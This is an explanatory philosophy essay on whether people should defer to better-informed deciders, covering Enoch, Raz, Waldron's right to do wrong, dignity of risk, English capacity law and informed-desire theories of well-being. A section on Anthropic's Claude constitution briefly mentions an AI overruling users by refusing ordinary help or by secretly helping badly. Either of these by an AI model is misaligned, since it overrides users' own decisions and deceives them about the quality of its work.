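Like other intuitions about good advisers, people's answers about partners may reflect their experience of bad advisers, such as meddling parents. Many people whose families arrange marriages might also answer differently. The intuition seems to show that it is reasonable to want to choose one's own partner, but not that everyone who lets a parent choose is missing something.

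The contrast with pensions is also imperfect. An expert may know which funds have low fees, but how much Ana should save depends partly on how much she wants to travel while she is young. She might reasonably decide that herself and let the expert choose the funds. Many decisions have one part that calls for expertise and another that shapes a person's life, and people don't have to delegate both.

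### Believing the adviser and choosing for yourself

Enoch's main purpose in the draft is to contrast decisions with beliefs. Suppose he thinks a mathematical formula is a theorem, but a colleague he knows to be much better at mathematics thinks it isn't. It would be irrational for him to keep his belief just because it is his own. He would in effect be saying that the formula is a theorem but that it probably isn't. He compares keeping the belief to judging a liquid's temperature with a finger when an accurate thermometer is at hand.

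A man can choose the partner his mother ranked second without any such contradiction. If he values making the choice, he is comparing having a partner he chose himself with having one his mother chose. He can consistently prefer the former while agreeing that his mother's choice would suit him better.

This gives Ana a reason to decide for herself even if she completely trusts the adviser about how the jobs will turn out. But it also raises a problem that is easy to miss in the example of the mother. Once Ana has heard the adviser's recommendation, she can choose that job herself and have both the final say and the better job. It is then unclear why choosing for herself would ever require her to choose a worse one.

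Most plausibly, she wants more than the final say. If she takes the job only because the adviser is right nine times in ten, she isn't responding to anything about the job itself. She can't tell her friends what she likes about it, only that the adviser recommended it. To shape her life by her own judgement, she would have to take a job for reasons she could see for herself, and those reasons might lead her to the other job.

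How much Ana has to give up depends on how well the adviser can explain the recommendation. Enoch notes that handing over a decision is a matter of degree, and that he could ask his mother for her reasoning as well as her verdict. If Ana's adviser tells her that people in the first job rarely keep their evenings free, and she cares about her evenings, she can take the second job for a reason of her own. But an adviser's skill may lie partly in noticing patterns that nobody can put into words, and then Ana has to choose between taking the better option and making a choice she understands.

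### When neither option is better

The calculations about Ana assumed that one of her possible jobs is the right one, but often there may not be a right one. Raz emphasized that many pairs of good things are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Suppose Ana is choosing between teaching in a village school and doing research in a large laboratory, and can't say that either would be better for her. If the jobs were equally good, an extra $500 a year for teaching would make teaching better. But the extra money probably wouldn't settle her choice, which suggests that the jobs weren't equal to begin with.

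If two jobs are incommensurable, the adviser can't pick the better one, because there is no ranking to discover. Knowing more about schools and laboratories might still help Ana see what each life would be like. But she loses nothing by choosing for herself, and her choice settles something the facts left open. Wall quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that people express their individuality "in the interstices of the objective rankings of value", through the particular mix of goods they choose.

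This also limits what we can infer from the adviser's record. When one job is better, perhaps because the other has a terrible boss or no future, the adviser picks the better one nine times in ten. It would be a mistake to apply that figure to a choice between two good but very different lives.

Enoch considers whether incommensurability explains the difference between decisions and beliefs. People can be good partners in many ways, and it is implausible that anyone could rank them all from best to worst. He thinks beliefs have hardly any virtues besides truth, which would explain why it never makes sense to prefer a belief because it is one's own. A similar explanation might cover pension plans, which differ in fewer important ways than partners do.

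But on its own this explains only why people should choose for themselves when they lose nothing by it. Enoch wants to explain why they might do so even when someone else would choose better. He suggests that even the less suitable partner usually has many good qualities. Choosing that partner therefore makes sense, and the choice can be valuable as an expression of who the person choosing is. If the less suitable option had nothing good about it, insisting on it would just be stubborn.

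This fits Raz's view that autonomy "is valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good", which Penner quotes in *Taking Raz Seriously*. Raz concluded that taking away bad options does not deprive people of any autonomy worth having. A law against dogfighting, for example, would take nothing valuable from someone who wanted to organize dogfights. Anyone who wanted to overrule people could use this conclusion to justify it by saying that the options they removed were worthless.

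In *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025), Enoch rejects Raz's claim as too strong. He thinks people can make bad choices autonomously, and that their doing so can matter even if their deepest commitments are mistaken. If he is right, running one's own life must have some value that doesn't come from the goods one chooses, and incommensurability can't be the whole explanation. In the draft, he gives this as one reason to doubt that incommensurability fully explains the difference between decisions and beliefs.

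### Deferring on moral questions

Enoch doesn't extend the partner case to moral decisions. He thinks there is something wrong with accepting a worse moral decision in order to make it yourself. Suppose a hospital manager has to decide which of two patients gets the last bed in intensive care. She admits that a colleague is a better judge of such questions, and the colleague would choose differently. If she insists on her own choice because she values thinking for herself, a patient may die for the sake of her autonomy.

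He tentatively gives two reasons for the difference. The first is that moral questions may involve less incommensurability than personal ones. This seems doubtful, since loyalty and fairness can be as hard to compare as teaching and research. The second reason is stronger. When someone chooses a partner, the reasons mostly concern their own life, so any loss from choosing for themselves falls largely on them, whereas moral reasons often concern other people, who gain nothing when the manager does her own thinking.

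In *A Defense of Moral Deference*, Enoch (2014) defends relying on others about moral questions, partly on the grounds that recognizing one's limits and acting accordingly can be an achievement. Other philosophers, including Alison Hills, stress moral understanding. Imagine a woman who apologizes to a friend only because someone wiser told her she had been cruel. The friend may reasonably want her to see for herself why it was cruel. But she can try to understand that after apologizing, so the friend's wish gives her no reason to rely on her own judgement and perhaps not apologize at all.

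Many people find it more troubling to defer about politics than about mathematics. Enoch's example is whether the Israeli government's plan to overhaul the courts was anti-democratic. He suspects that people confuse deferring to someone reliable with deferring to someone powerful. Politicians care far more about what people think of their plans for the courts than about who believes a theorem. This is a good reason to be careful about whom to trust, but it doesn't show that anyone should ignore a colleague who really does know more.

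Ana's choice is partly moral too. If taking one job would mean breaking a promise to her sister, her sister has a stake in the decision, and Ana's wish to choose for herself wouldn't justify getting the moral part wrong.

### Is it fetishistic to want the choice to be yours?

The archer example contains a serious objection to refusing a better decider. Enoch says in a footnote that a good archer should probably aim only to hit the bullseye. If she accepted a lower chance of hitting it to raise her chance of hitting it through skill, she would be "objectionably fetishistic", caring more about her own achievement than about hitting the bullseye, which is what makes it an achievement. Ana seems to be doing very much the same thing if she turns down an adviser who is right nine times in ten so that she can be right seven times in ten on her own.

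A similar worry is that, if resisting temptation unaided is so valuable, perhaps the cafeteria owner should put the bacon at eye level to give customers more to resist. Enoch accepts that there might be some reason to do this, as there is when friends set each other challenges, but thinks other reasons could easily outweigh it. His main answer is that people usually shouldn't make autonomy their aim.

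Enoch borrows the social theorist Jon Elster's idea, from *Sour Grapes* (1983), of states that are "essentially by-products", which people get only by aiming at something else. Trying to be spontaneous is self-contradictory, and trying hard to fall asleep tends to keep people awake. In other cases, a person can get what she aims at, but aiming at it ruins its value. Someone might seek heartbreak because she thinks a life without it would be shallow, but the heartbreak she found would hardly be worth having. Enoch thinks autonomy is like this in many cases. He compares it to excellence, which people achieve by doing other things excellently. Wall similarly calls autonomy's value "adverbial", since it lies in how people pursue their goals and most people never make autonomy a goal.

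This is a plausible description of most lives. People come to govern their own lives by raising children, building businesses and moving to cities they like, and someone who did these things only to be autonomous would seem to have missed their point. The description also explains how autonomy can be valuable even though it would be odd to think about autonomy much.

It is less clear that Ana still has a reason to refuse the adviser. If she should aim at a good job rather than at autonomy, the best way to get one is to defer. People can fall asleep by giving up on sleep and reading a dull book, but Ana won't gain autonomy by forgetting about it and pursuing the best job, because that leads her to the adviser. When someone else chooses better, pursuing other goods no longer produces autonomy as a by-product.

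Enoch accepts that autonomy isn't always a by-product. He thinks a person choosing a partner can sometimes refuse the better match precisely because she values choosing for herself. He doesn't fully explain why valuing choice in this way isn't fetishistic too. It may be because she has reasons to choose for herself that aren't about autonomy. She may want to love someone for what she sees in him, and he may want her to. Her mother can find a suitable man, but can't see those things in him for her. If making the decision is part of what a person wants, as it is for the chess player who wants to play her own game, she can refuse a better decider without caring about autonomy, and end up more autonomous as a result.

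Whether this helps Ana depends on what she wants from the job. The adviser can get her good colleagues, interesting work and free evenings, and if those are what she wants, insisting on her own choice does look fetishistic. But she may want to back her own idea of what is worth doing and see whether she was right, which the adviser can't do for her. Plenty of people want something like this from their careers, though probably not all of them would give up a fifth of the difference between a good job and a bad one to get it.

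On the by-product view, people can still have reasons to pursue autonomy indirectly. People can't fall asleep by trying, but they can make sleep easier by buying better curtains. Similarly, Ana can take up projects that will require her to use her own judgement. Other people can also have reasons to support her autonomy even if she shouldn't aim at it herself, so a good adviser might explain more and make fewer decisions for her, if she is willing.

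Enoch suggests, more speculatively, that autonomy may be a by-product in each single decision but a sensible aim for a life as a whole. This would produce a problem like one the philosopher Warren Quinn described, in which a man wears a device that delivers a tiny electric current. Each week he can permanently turn it up by an amount too small to notice, for a large sum of money. Each increase seems worth it, but eventually he is in such pain that he would give all the money back to be rid of it. Deferring could work the same way. Each time Ana defers, she gets a better result and gives up an amount of authorship too small to matter, but after forty years she has given up nearly all of it.

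She could avoid this by deciding in advance which kinds of decision to make herself, such as those about her work and the people she lives with. But a rule like that would sometimes require her to keep a decision that the adviser would make much better, even though deferring once would barely affect how autonomous her life was. If she made an exception every time this happened, the rule wouldn't protect anything.

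## Autonomy as a right to make mistakes

Suppose Ana keeps the decision about which job to take, and the adviser can see that she is about to choose the worse one. Her right to choose wouldn't be worth much if she lost it whenever she was about to choose badly. But a right to choose badly sounds odd, and some people have thought it a contradiction.

### Waldron's argument

In *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron imagined someone who wins a lottery fairly, spends all the money on racehorses and champagne, and refuses to give any of it to a desperately deserving charity. Many people would say that the winner acts wrongly but that nobody may take the money from him, and Waldron thought both could be true.

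In his 1858 debates with Stephen Douglas, Abraham Lincoln argued that anyone who admitted slavery was wrong could not logically say that people had a right to it. He was correct about slavery, but his conclusion doesn't require the principle that no one can have a right to do wrong. A slaveholder has no right to keep slaves because doing so violates their rights, whereas the lottery winner hasn't taken anything that belonged to the charity.

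The apparent contradiction comes from two meanings of "right", which *Rights to Do Wrong*, Pomona College's class notes on Waldron, calls a liberty and a claim-right. A person has a liberty to do something if she has no duty not to do it, and a claim-right to do it if other people have a duty not to stop her. If the lottery winner has a duty to help the charity, he has no liberty to spend everything on himself. Other people may still have a duty to leave him alone, which doesn't conflict with his duty because the two belong to different people.

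Waldron can reply that an act's wrongness is a reason to criticize the winner or try to persuade him, but that using force to stop him needs a further justification. So people can't end an argument about what they should do by pointing to their rights. Muñoz, in *The Right to Do Wrong*, gives the example of someone who is told she should get a flu shot and answers that she can do what she wants with her own body. She may be acting within her rights and still be acting unwisely. Even if Ana has a right to take the worse job, the adviser may tell her bluntly that it is worse.

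All this shows only that there can be a right to do wrong. Waldron also claimed that there must be one, given what rights are for, which the Pomona College notes call the strong claim. Rights protect people's choices in important parts of life, such as politics, speech and personal relationships, where many options are morally wrong. If rights didn't cover the wrong options, a person would have a right to make only the required choice whenever morality required one. She would be free to choose only between morally indifferent options, and Waldron thought most of those choices were trivial. Muñoz's example is choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. A right that protected only choices like that would do very little for anyone's autonomy.

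### Do people need protection for wrong choices?

Bolinger (2017), in *Revisiting the right to do wrong*, denies that the permissible choices are so trivial. Suppose a woman has a free Saturday and could rest, visit a lonely neighbour or work at a food bank. None of these is wrong, but some are morally better than others, so her choice can express and develop her character. She can also shape her life through non-moral choices, such as whether to become a violinist or a vet. Bolinger concludes that people can have autonomy without a right to do wrong.

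Bolinger also explains why such a right seems real. People who might interfere can misjudge who is acting wrongly, and interfering with an innocent person is usually worse than leaving a wrongdoer alone. They should therefore be cautious, and this caution can look like respect for a right. If Bolinger is right, protection from interference depends partly on how often they misjudge others, and a decider who never misjudged anyone would not need to be cautious.

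Ori Herstein (2012) sides with Waldron in *Defending the right to do wrong*. He argues that people need some protected choice to do wrong in order to live autonomously and shape their own moral character. For example, a man can't show that he keeps his promises freely if someone else would have forced him to keep them. Herstein accepts that critics may have shown that autonomy supports such rights less strongly and less often than Waldron suggested. But he thinks that at least some of these rights exist, and that no critic has shown the idea to be incoherent.

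Bolinger shows that people would have plenty of meaningful choices without a right to do wrong, but they could still lose something. Someone who could only be more or less generous, and never cruel, would have less say over her own character than people have now. This doesn't settle whether that extra say is worth the harm that cruel people do.

### Choices that are bad only for the chooser

Waldron was writing about moral wrongs, and Ana may not wrong anyone by taking the worse job. *Rights to Do Wrongs* (2023) treats foolish choices as the broader category, since liberty includes a right to make them and only some are wrongful. But Waldron's argument needs some changes before it applies to choices that are merely foolish.

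Most people would agree that Ana has no duty to take the job that is better for her. She therefore has a liberty to take the worse one, and there is no puzzle about how she could have a right to take it despite a duty not to.

The case for interfering is harder to answer with Ana, though, because she is the one who gains if the adviser stops her. If someone took the lottery winner's money and gave it to the charity, the charity would gain at his expense, so his right protects his interests against other people's. It is strange to defend a choice that damages Ana's interests by appealing to a right that exists to protect them. Anyone who applies Waldron's conclusion to Ana has to add either that making the decision is an important interest of hers, or that her right doesn't rest on her interests at all.

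The strong claim also changes. Suppose Ana has five offers, worth 100, 90, 80, 40 and 10 to her. A right that covered only the best choice would protect one offer and leave her nothing to choose between. Waldron's point is even stronger here than it was about morality, because several options are often morally permissible but usually only one is best. But a version of Bolinger's reply also works. If Ana had a right to take any offer worth at least 80, she could choose among three jobs that might lead to very different lives, and she could still make a mistake that left her 20 points worse off. An adviser who blocked only the two worst offers would leave her most of what people want from choosing. So the claim that rights would otherwise be trivial supports a right to make moderate mistakes much more than a right to make ruinous ones.

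### What if someone could prevent every mistake?

People who say that everyone has a right to make mistakes may mean that mistakes teach, that people can't have a valuable freedom without sometimes making mistakes, or that a person is entitled to err even if she learns nothing from it. With an ordinary adviser, all three claims tend to support letting the person choose for herself. They may not if Ana's adviser is always right and can block any bad choice before it does harm.

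If mistakes matter because they teach, the adviser should let some happen. Ana may judge managers better after working for a charming bully. But an adviser who could prevent every mistake could also choose which ones to allow, as parents do when they let a child waste her pocket money but not run into the road. Ana could learn about managers on a three-month contract instead of in a job she had moved abroad for. Lessons also need to be useful later, so this reason doesn't apply to a mistake at the end of someone's life. How much people learn by deciding unaided is a question for psychologists. The value of learning is therefore a reason to permit some small mistakes, but it is far too weak to establish a right to make them.

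The idea that freedom requires tolerating mistakes can be understood in two ways. The more familiar one is practical. Societies have tolerated foolish choices because officials who prevented them would also prevent many good ones. Mill's worry that the public would interfere in the wrong place and Bolinger's point about caution are both of this kind. A flawless adviser would prevent only the foolish choices, so societies would no longer need to tolerate them.

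Alternatively, freedom may require that mistakes be possible. The Pomona notes argue that making the right choice loses some of its value if a person couldn't have made the wrong one. If so, an adviser who blocked every mistake would also take something from Ana's good choices. A 1969 example by Harry Frankfurt casts some doubt on this. Frankfurt imagined someone who stands by, ready to make a man act in a certain way, but never has to because the man does it anyway. The man couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems to have acted entirely on his own. Ana's adviser would be like the person standing by in the 70 cases out of 100 in which she picks the better job herself. She would choose just as she would have without the adviser, and it is hard to say what those 70 choices have lost.

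A person's choices may lose something if she knows that an adviser will prevent her mistakes. She would have less reason to think hard about a choice that could not go wrong, and less reason to be proud of it afterwards. A tightrope walker with a safety net still has to walk the rope, because the net only limits the harm from a fall, whereas this adviser would move her foot to prevent one. So this version of the argument survives in part, but it only supports leaving mistakes possible and gives no reason to be glad when one happens.

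The adviser's record doesn't affect the claim that Ana is entitled to make mistakes, because that claim, like Feinberg's idea of personal sovereignty, is about who may decide. But like the right Groll describes, it may not persuade anyone who doesn't already accept it. It also gives Ana no reason to choose for herself, since she keeps the entitlement when she defers.

### The dignity of risk

Care homes and hospitals have had to take a position on this, because they can often prevent the mistakes of the people they look after. In the United States, carers tended to protect people with intellectual disabilities from almost everything when Robert Perske wrote *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972), whose title uses the standard term of the time. Perske argued that reasonable risks should be part of these people's daily lives, as they already were in Denmark and Sweden. He warned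 that overprotection may look kind but "can be really evil", because too much of it can "smother people emotionally". According to *Dignity of risk* (2021), people have since applied the idea to the elderly, people with mental health problems and children.

Suppose a man with an intellectual disability wants to take the bus to work alone. He may get lost, but he may also learn the route, and he will meet people other than his carers. A better-informed decider could get him many of these benefits at less risk. For example, he could take the bus with a phone that showed his carers where he was, so they could fetch him if he got lost. Perske's defenders should welcome the phone, as long as he agrees to carry it.

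Perske also wrote of a "dehumanizing indignity in safety", and the phone may not remove that. A grown man whose carers let him take only the risks they have approved may feel that they don't regard him as an adult. This objection is closer to the idea that he is entitled to take risks, but Perske asked only for reasonable ones. Somebody has to decide which risks are reasonable, and if the carers do, the man has less of a right than the phrase suggests.

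*Dignity of risk*, a 2011 post on a health care ethics blog, describes doctors and nurses whose patients include people who are chronically depressed and suicidal. The staff couldn't always cure the depression. They asked patients and their families what they wanted from life and how much risk they could tolerate, and sometimes concluded that living with a known risk was better than making safety the main goal. This approach still aims at a good life for the patient, but it rejects the assumption that the safest life is the best one, as a well-informed adviser would too.

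### Unwise decisions in English law

In England and Wales, section 1(4) of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* provides that nobody counts as incapable of deciding "merely because he makes an unwise decision". Others must assume that an adult has capacity until someone shows otherwise. A person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. If she lacks capacity, others must decide in her best interests.

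Section 1(4) is a rule about evidence, though people often describe it as a right to make unwise decisions. It prevents doctors from inferring that a patient can't decide just because she has decided badly. The word "merely" still lets them treat a strange decision as a reason to look more closely. Mark Hedley, a retired High Court judge, put quotation marks around "right" in the title of a 2013 speech, *The "right" to take foolish decisions*. Jenkinson and Chamberlain, writing for social workers, warn that simplifying the principle's wording in guidance can have serious unintended consequences for clients. A social worker who remembers only that people may make unwise decisions might leave someone in danger without checking whether he understands the danger.

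The right is older than the Act. In a 1993 law report, Lord Donaldson stated that an adult with capacity may refuse treatment whether her reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". MacDonald (2015) quotes this at the start of *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V*, a judgment that shows how much the right can protect.

The case concerned a woman known as C, who had damaged her liver and kidneys in a suicide attempt. She needed dialysis for four hours three times a week, and without it she would probably die within five to ten days. One of her doctors put the chance that her kidneys would recover at 85 to 95%, though the doctors agreed this was falling with time. C refused further dialysis. All her life she had valued youth, beauty, money and what she called a life that "sparkles", and in the past year she had been through breast cancer, the end of a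 long relationship, and the loss of her business and home. The hospital asked the court to declare that she lacked capacity and to let staff treat her, using restraint if necessary.

The judge called the case finely balanced, decided that C had capacity, and dismissed the hospital's application. C died later that month. The judge didn't ask whether refusing was good for her. He explained that if courts considered the merits of a refusal when they assessed capacity, they would risk "penalising individuality and demanding conformity". He also quoted Mr Justice Peter Jackson's warning against letting "the tail of welfare" wag "the dog of capacity". That warning comes from 39 Essex Chambers' *Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust v JB* (2014), a case about a woman with schizophrenia who resisted an operation to remove part of her leg.

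C couldn't learn from a mistake that killed her, so the value of learning can't explain the decision. If protecting a freedom required accepting her refusal, the loss was very great. An entitlement to decide explains the decision best. But she may not have made a mistake. Her daughter thought the refusal fitted the values C had always lived by, and forced dialysis would have meant heavy sedation at every session. People appalled by Arneson's example of Tom, who wants to end his life over a disappointment, will find some of the same features in C's case, but she was refusing treatment that doctors could have given her only by overpowering her.

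Suppose the hospital had owned a machine that predicted, with perfect accuracy, that C would recover and be glad to be alive. Under the Act, the decision would still have been C's. A person has to understand the reasonably foreseeable consequences of her choice, so C would have had to understand and weigh the prediction.

But it could also put her right at risk. If C heard the prediction and dismissed it, a psychiatrist might conclude that she couldn't use or weigh the information. The more reliable the machine was, the more any disagreement with it would look like a symptom. University Hospital Southampton's *Unwise decisions* tells doctors and nurses not to let their humane wish for a good outcome override evidence that a patient has capacity. They would find that advice much harder to follow if they had a perfect machine's prediction.

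### Will and preferences

English law gives the right to make mistakes only to people who have mental capacity. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the UN committee that monitors the convention took this to mean that no one should lose the power to make legally valid decisions because of poor decision-making skills. The committee said that states should help people decide instead of deciding for them. If serious efforts to find out what a person wants have failed, others should act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences rather than on her best interests. The committee added that safeguards against undue influence must respect a person's "right to take risks and make mistakes".

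The change matters most when someone's wishes would harm them. Mr B needed an amputation to survive and lacked the capacity to decide whether to have it. According to University Hospital Southampton, he had opposed the operation for a year, and he told the judge about his religious beliefs, his expectation of entering heaven and his refusal to live in a nursing home. The hospital argued that a person's wishes could count for less when they lacked capacity. The judge replied that Mr B without his illnesses and unusual beliefs would be like an "unmusical Mozart", and ruled that amputating against his will was not in his best interests. Series (2016) places the case in a continuing debate about whether English law can satisfy Article 12. Mr B got what he wanted only because a judge gave his wishes great weight, whereas on the committee's view they should not have needed the judge's approval.

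Critics think the committee went too far. In 2015 Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* that its reading of Article 12 could undermine disabled people's other rights, including their rights to health and life. Suppose a man in a psychotic episode refuses food because he believes his family has poisoned it. If doctors must follow his preferences, he may starve because of a belief he would reject once well. The committee's supporters can reply that patiently supporting the person resolves many such cases, and that doctors tend to question people's capacity only when they disagree with those people's decisions. Both points are fair, but support may not work before the man is in danger.

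Another objection is that a person's will and her preferences can conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler understands a person's will as her settled values and commitments, and her preferences as what she wants at the moment. The man who refuses food prefers not to eat, but his will is probably to stay alive. The committee gave little guidance on which should take priority. If his will does, someone else has to decide what it is and overrule him on that basis. This would promote what Enoch calls non-alienation at the expense of sovereignty, and it may be hard to distinguish from acting in his best interests. This is even harder with someone who has a profound lifelong disability and has never been able to express settled values, because an "interpretation" of her will could easily be the interpreter's own opinion.

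These objections don't defeat the argument for starting with what people want, and Mr B's case shows how far a court can go in that direction without giving up the best-interests standard. But they show that replacing "best interests" with what a person wants still leaves a better-informed decider, who now has to judge what she really wants instead of what is good for her. A machine that knew her very well might be better than she is at judging that too.

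### A rule written for an AI

In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude AI models. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the company describes the document as a crucial part of how it trains them. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to respect people's right to make choices "within their own purview", including choices that may harm the person making them. If someone wants to do something legal but very dangerous, or to start a risky personal venture, Claude may express concern but should accept that the decision is theirs.

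The rule doesn't depend on people being good judges of their own interests, and nothing in it suggests that the right would shrink if Claude became better at predicting how the venture would turn out. That makes the right look like an entitlement. The rule also requires more than Waldron's right, which is a right against interference and doesn't oblige anyone to help. The constitution says that if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude should voice its concerns and then try to fix it that way. Requiring help matters because an AI model usually can't stop people from doing things. Its main ways of overruling them are refusing to help and helping badly without saying so, and the constitution rules out the second.

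Claude should also consider users' wellbeing, which in the constitution includes their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. If a user mentions that their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it, but it should not be paternalistic. The constitution lists autonomy and wellbeing, in no particular order, among the values that Claude has to balance using its own judgement. Some protections are firmer. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the January text, says that by default Claude should always point users to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, whatever the business deploying it has asked for, though the user still decides what to do.

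These instructions are slightly in tension. If a decision is the user's to make, then in Groll's terms her will should settle the matter. But if her autonomy is one value to balance against others, a large enough threat to her wellbeing could outweigh it. Perhaps Claude should weigh these values when it decides what to say, how strongly to warn her and whether to help, while treating the choice itself as hers to make. That reading would fit most of the examples, but the constitution doesn't state it explicitly.

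Leaving a user free to choose doesn't settle whether Claude should choose for her when she asks it to. The closest guidance in the constitution is that relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve her own skills probably shouldn't just get the answer. By this test, Claude could pick a job for Ana if, on reflection, she would be glad she had asked. But Claude would have to predict whether she would be, and she might disagree with the prediction.

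## By whose standard is a choice better?

Asking whether Ana would be glad afterwards is only one way to judge the adviser's pick. So far in this example, she and the adviser have agreed about what makes one job better for her than another. If they disagree, the claim that the adviser is right nine times in ten means little until someone says what counts as right.

### Four measures

We could judge a job by how Ana feels day to day while doing it, by whether she chooses it when nobody steers her, or by whether she says five years later that she is glad she took it. We could also try to work out which job she would want if she knew everything relevant about all of them.

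These measures fit different theories of well-being. The Happier Lives Institute connects feelings with hedonism, wants with desire theories, and people's judgements of how well their lives are going with life satisfaction theories. Ana's unaided choice and her fully informed choice both fit desire theories, but they can differ greatly.

Suppose she has four job offers. The council office has short hours and friendly colleagues. The bank pays the most, and large salaries tend to distract her. The ambulance service is exhausting, but most people who join come to feel that no other work matters as much. She would hardly consider the boatyard, because she doesn't know how much she would enjoy building things.

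| | Council office | Bank | Ambulance service | Boatyard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her average mood at work, out of 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Chance that she picks it when left alone | 15% | 65% | 15% | 5% |
| How glad she is after five years, out of 10 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Where she would rank it if fully informed | 3rd | 4th | 2nd | 1st |

A different job comes out better on each measure. An adviser who sent everyone like Ana to the ambulance service would have an excellent record if we asked those people about it five years later, but a terrible one if we measured their mood.

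If the better job is whichever one Ana would pick unaided, she is always right and an adviser could at best match her, so nobody can use that standard to argue that she should defer. Judging the jobs by her mood avoids this problem, but mood may not be her standard. If she would rather do hard work that matters to her than pleasant work that doesn't, an adviser who sends her to the council office is replacing her values with someone else's.

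The fully informed choice looks more promising, because it starts from what Ana wants and corrects only her mistakes.

### What Ana would want if she knew everything

An essay on the forum LessWrong by crazy88 and a co-author explains why philosophers arrived at this measure. Someone may want to drink from a glass because they think it holds water when it holds bleach. Getting what they want would be bad for them, so perhaps their good is what they would want if they knew the facts. This isn't quite right either, because looking up a film's times may be good for someone who wants to see it, yet a fully informed version of them would already know the times and have no desire to look.

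In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem by treating the informed person as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors in reasoning. We imagine an Ana who knows exactly what each job would be like and ask what she would want the actual Ana to pursue. The informed Ana already knows how to build a boat, so she might have no use for an apprenticeship at the boatyard, but she could still want the actual Ana to take it.

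This account fits the case for deferring well. Nobody can consult the informed Ana, but a better-informed decider could come closer to what she would advise than the actual Ana does. The decider's choice would then be better by Ana's own standard, even when she disagrees with it.

### Can anyone appreciate every life?

In a review, Norlin (1995) sets out two objections that the philosopher Connie Rosati raised to accounts like Railton's. The first is that a person's good has to connect with something she cares about. For example, a woman who lacks empathy might freely point out her friends' faults. Her informed self would need empathy to understand how much this hurts them, but the woman herself may not care what an empathetic version of her would want. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order the dessert a chocolate-loving version of herself would choose.

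Rosati's other objection is that the informed self may be impossible. An informed choice between liquorice and peach ice cream is easy to imagine, because eating one doesn't change how the other tastes. But suppose the woman is choosing between a life of close attention to other people's feelings and a life of cheerful obtuseness. To appreciate either life fully, she would have to be the sort of person who lives it. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

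David Sobel reached a similar conclusion in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), which calls the approach "unworkable". According to crazy88 and their co-author, Sobel thinks that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. The best solution he can find is for the informed Ana to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and get all her memories back at the end. But remembering five years on an ambulance alongside five years in a boatyard is very different from having known only the ambulance, so she might still misjudge both lives, and the process might drive her mad.

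Sobel adds that people's outlooks change, so Ana would have many informed selves, one for each moment of her life, and they might give conflicting advice. They might even decide that the actual Ana would be better off dead, because her life would seem so limited compared with theirs. People sometimes make the same mistake when they imagine living with a severe brain injury and compare that life with their current one.

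### Replies

Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to full information. We could instead ask what Ana would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. She can learn that the bank is about to close her department without living forty years as a banker. Much of what a good adviser knows is like this, and it can improve her choice without turning her into someone else.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, also limits the informed self. He argues that what this self could reasonably want Ana to want depends on what it could reliably convey to her. This would help with Rosati's first objection, since the informed Ana couldn't recommend a life on grounds the actual Ana couldn't take in. But it would weaken the case for an adviser whose skill is noticing patterns nobody can put into words.

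crazy88 and the co-author reply to Sobel by accepting that there are many informed selves and letting them vote. They were writing about Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster". Such an AI would need a way to estimate what is good for people, but it wouldn't need a definition that worked in every possible case. It could simulate many versions of a person, each of whom had developed differently, and have them vote and trade with one another. No version would need amnesia. The essay accepts that the versions might still look down on the actual person's life, and that none of them would know what all the other lives were like.

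Voting has its own difficulties. Suppose three informed versions of Ana rank her offers as follows, leaving out the bank.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Boatyard | Ambulance service | Council office |
| Version 2 | Ambulance service | Council office | Boatyard |
| Version 3 | Council office | Boatyard | Ambulance service |

Two of the three prefer the boatyard to the ambulance service, two prefer the ambulance service to the council office, and two prefer the council office to the boatyard. Whichever job we name, a majority would rather have another one. Trading might produce a winner, but different rules could produce a different winner.

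A more modest reply seems better. If every informed version of Ana would reject the bank, the bank is a worse choice for her, and an adviser who steers her away from it does better by her own standard. If the versions disagree about the other three jobs, perhaps none of those is better for her than the others, as Raz thought was true of many good lives. This reply keeps most of what is attractive in Railton's account and covers the obvious mistakes, but it may not settle the choices that matter most to her.

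### When a choice changes the person who makes it

People's values may have changed by the time they are asked whether a choice was better. This is a drawback of asking them afterwards, though doing so seems simpler than imagining what they would want if they knew everything.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned in any other way and change what they care about. A central example is having a first child. A woman can read books and talk to parents, but on Paul's view she can't know what being a parent will be like for her. She also can't safely judge the outcome by her present preferences, because having the child may replace them. Paul suggests that she can instead ask whether she wants to find out who she would become.

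Paul may underrate what people can learn from others. If nearly everyone who resembled Ana had left the ambulance service in despair, she would have a good reason not to join, whatever the work felt like. It is less clear what she should conclude if nearly everyone who joined was glad, because they may have learned on the job to value what it offers.

Suppose that 90% of people who join the ambulance service are glad they did five years later, and so are 90% of people who join the boatyard. An adviser who chose between the two by tossing a coin would satisfy 90% of clients. That figure would not be evidence of skill, even though it would sound like the record of an excellent judge.

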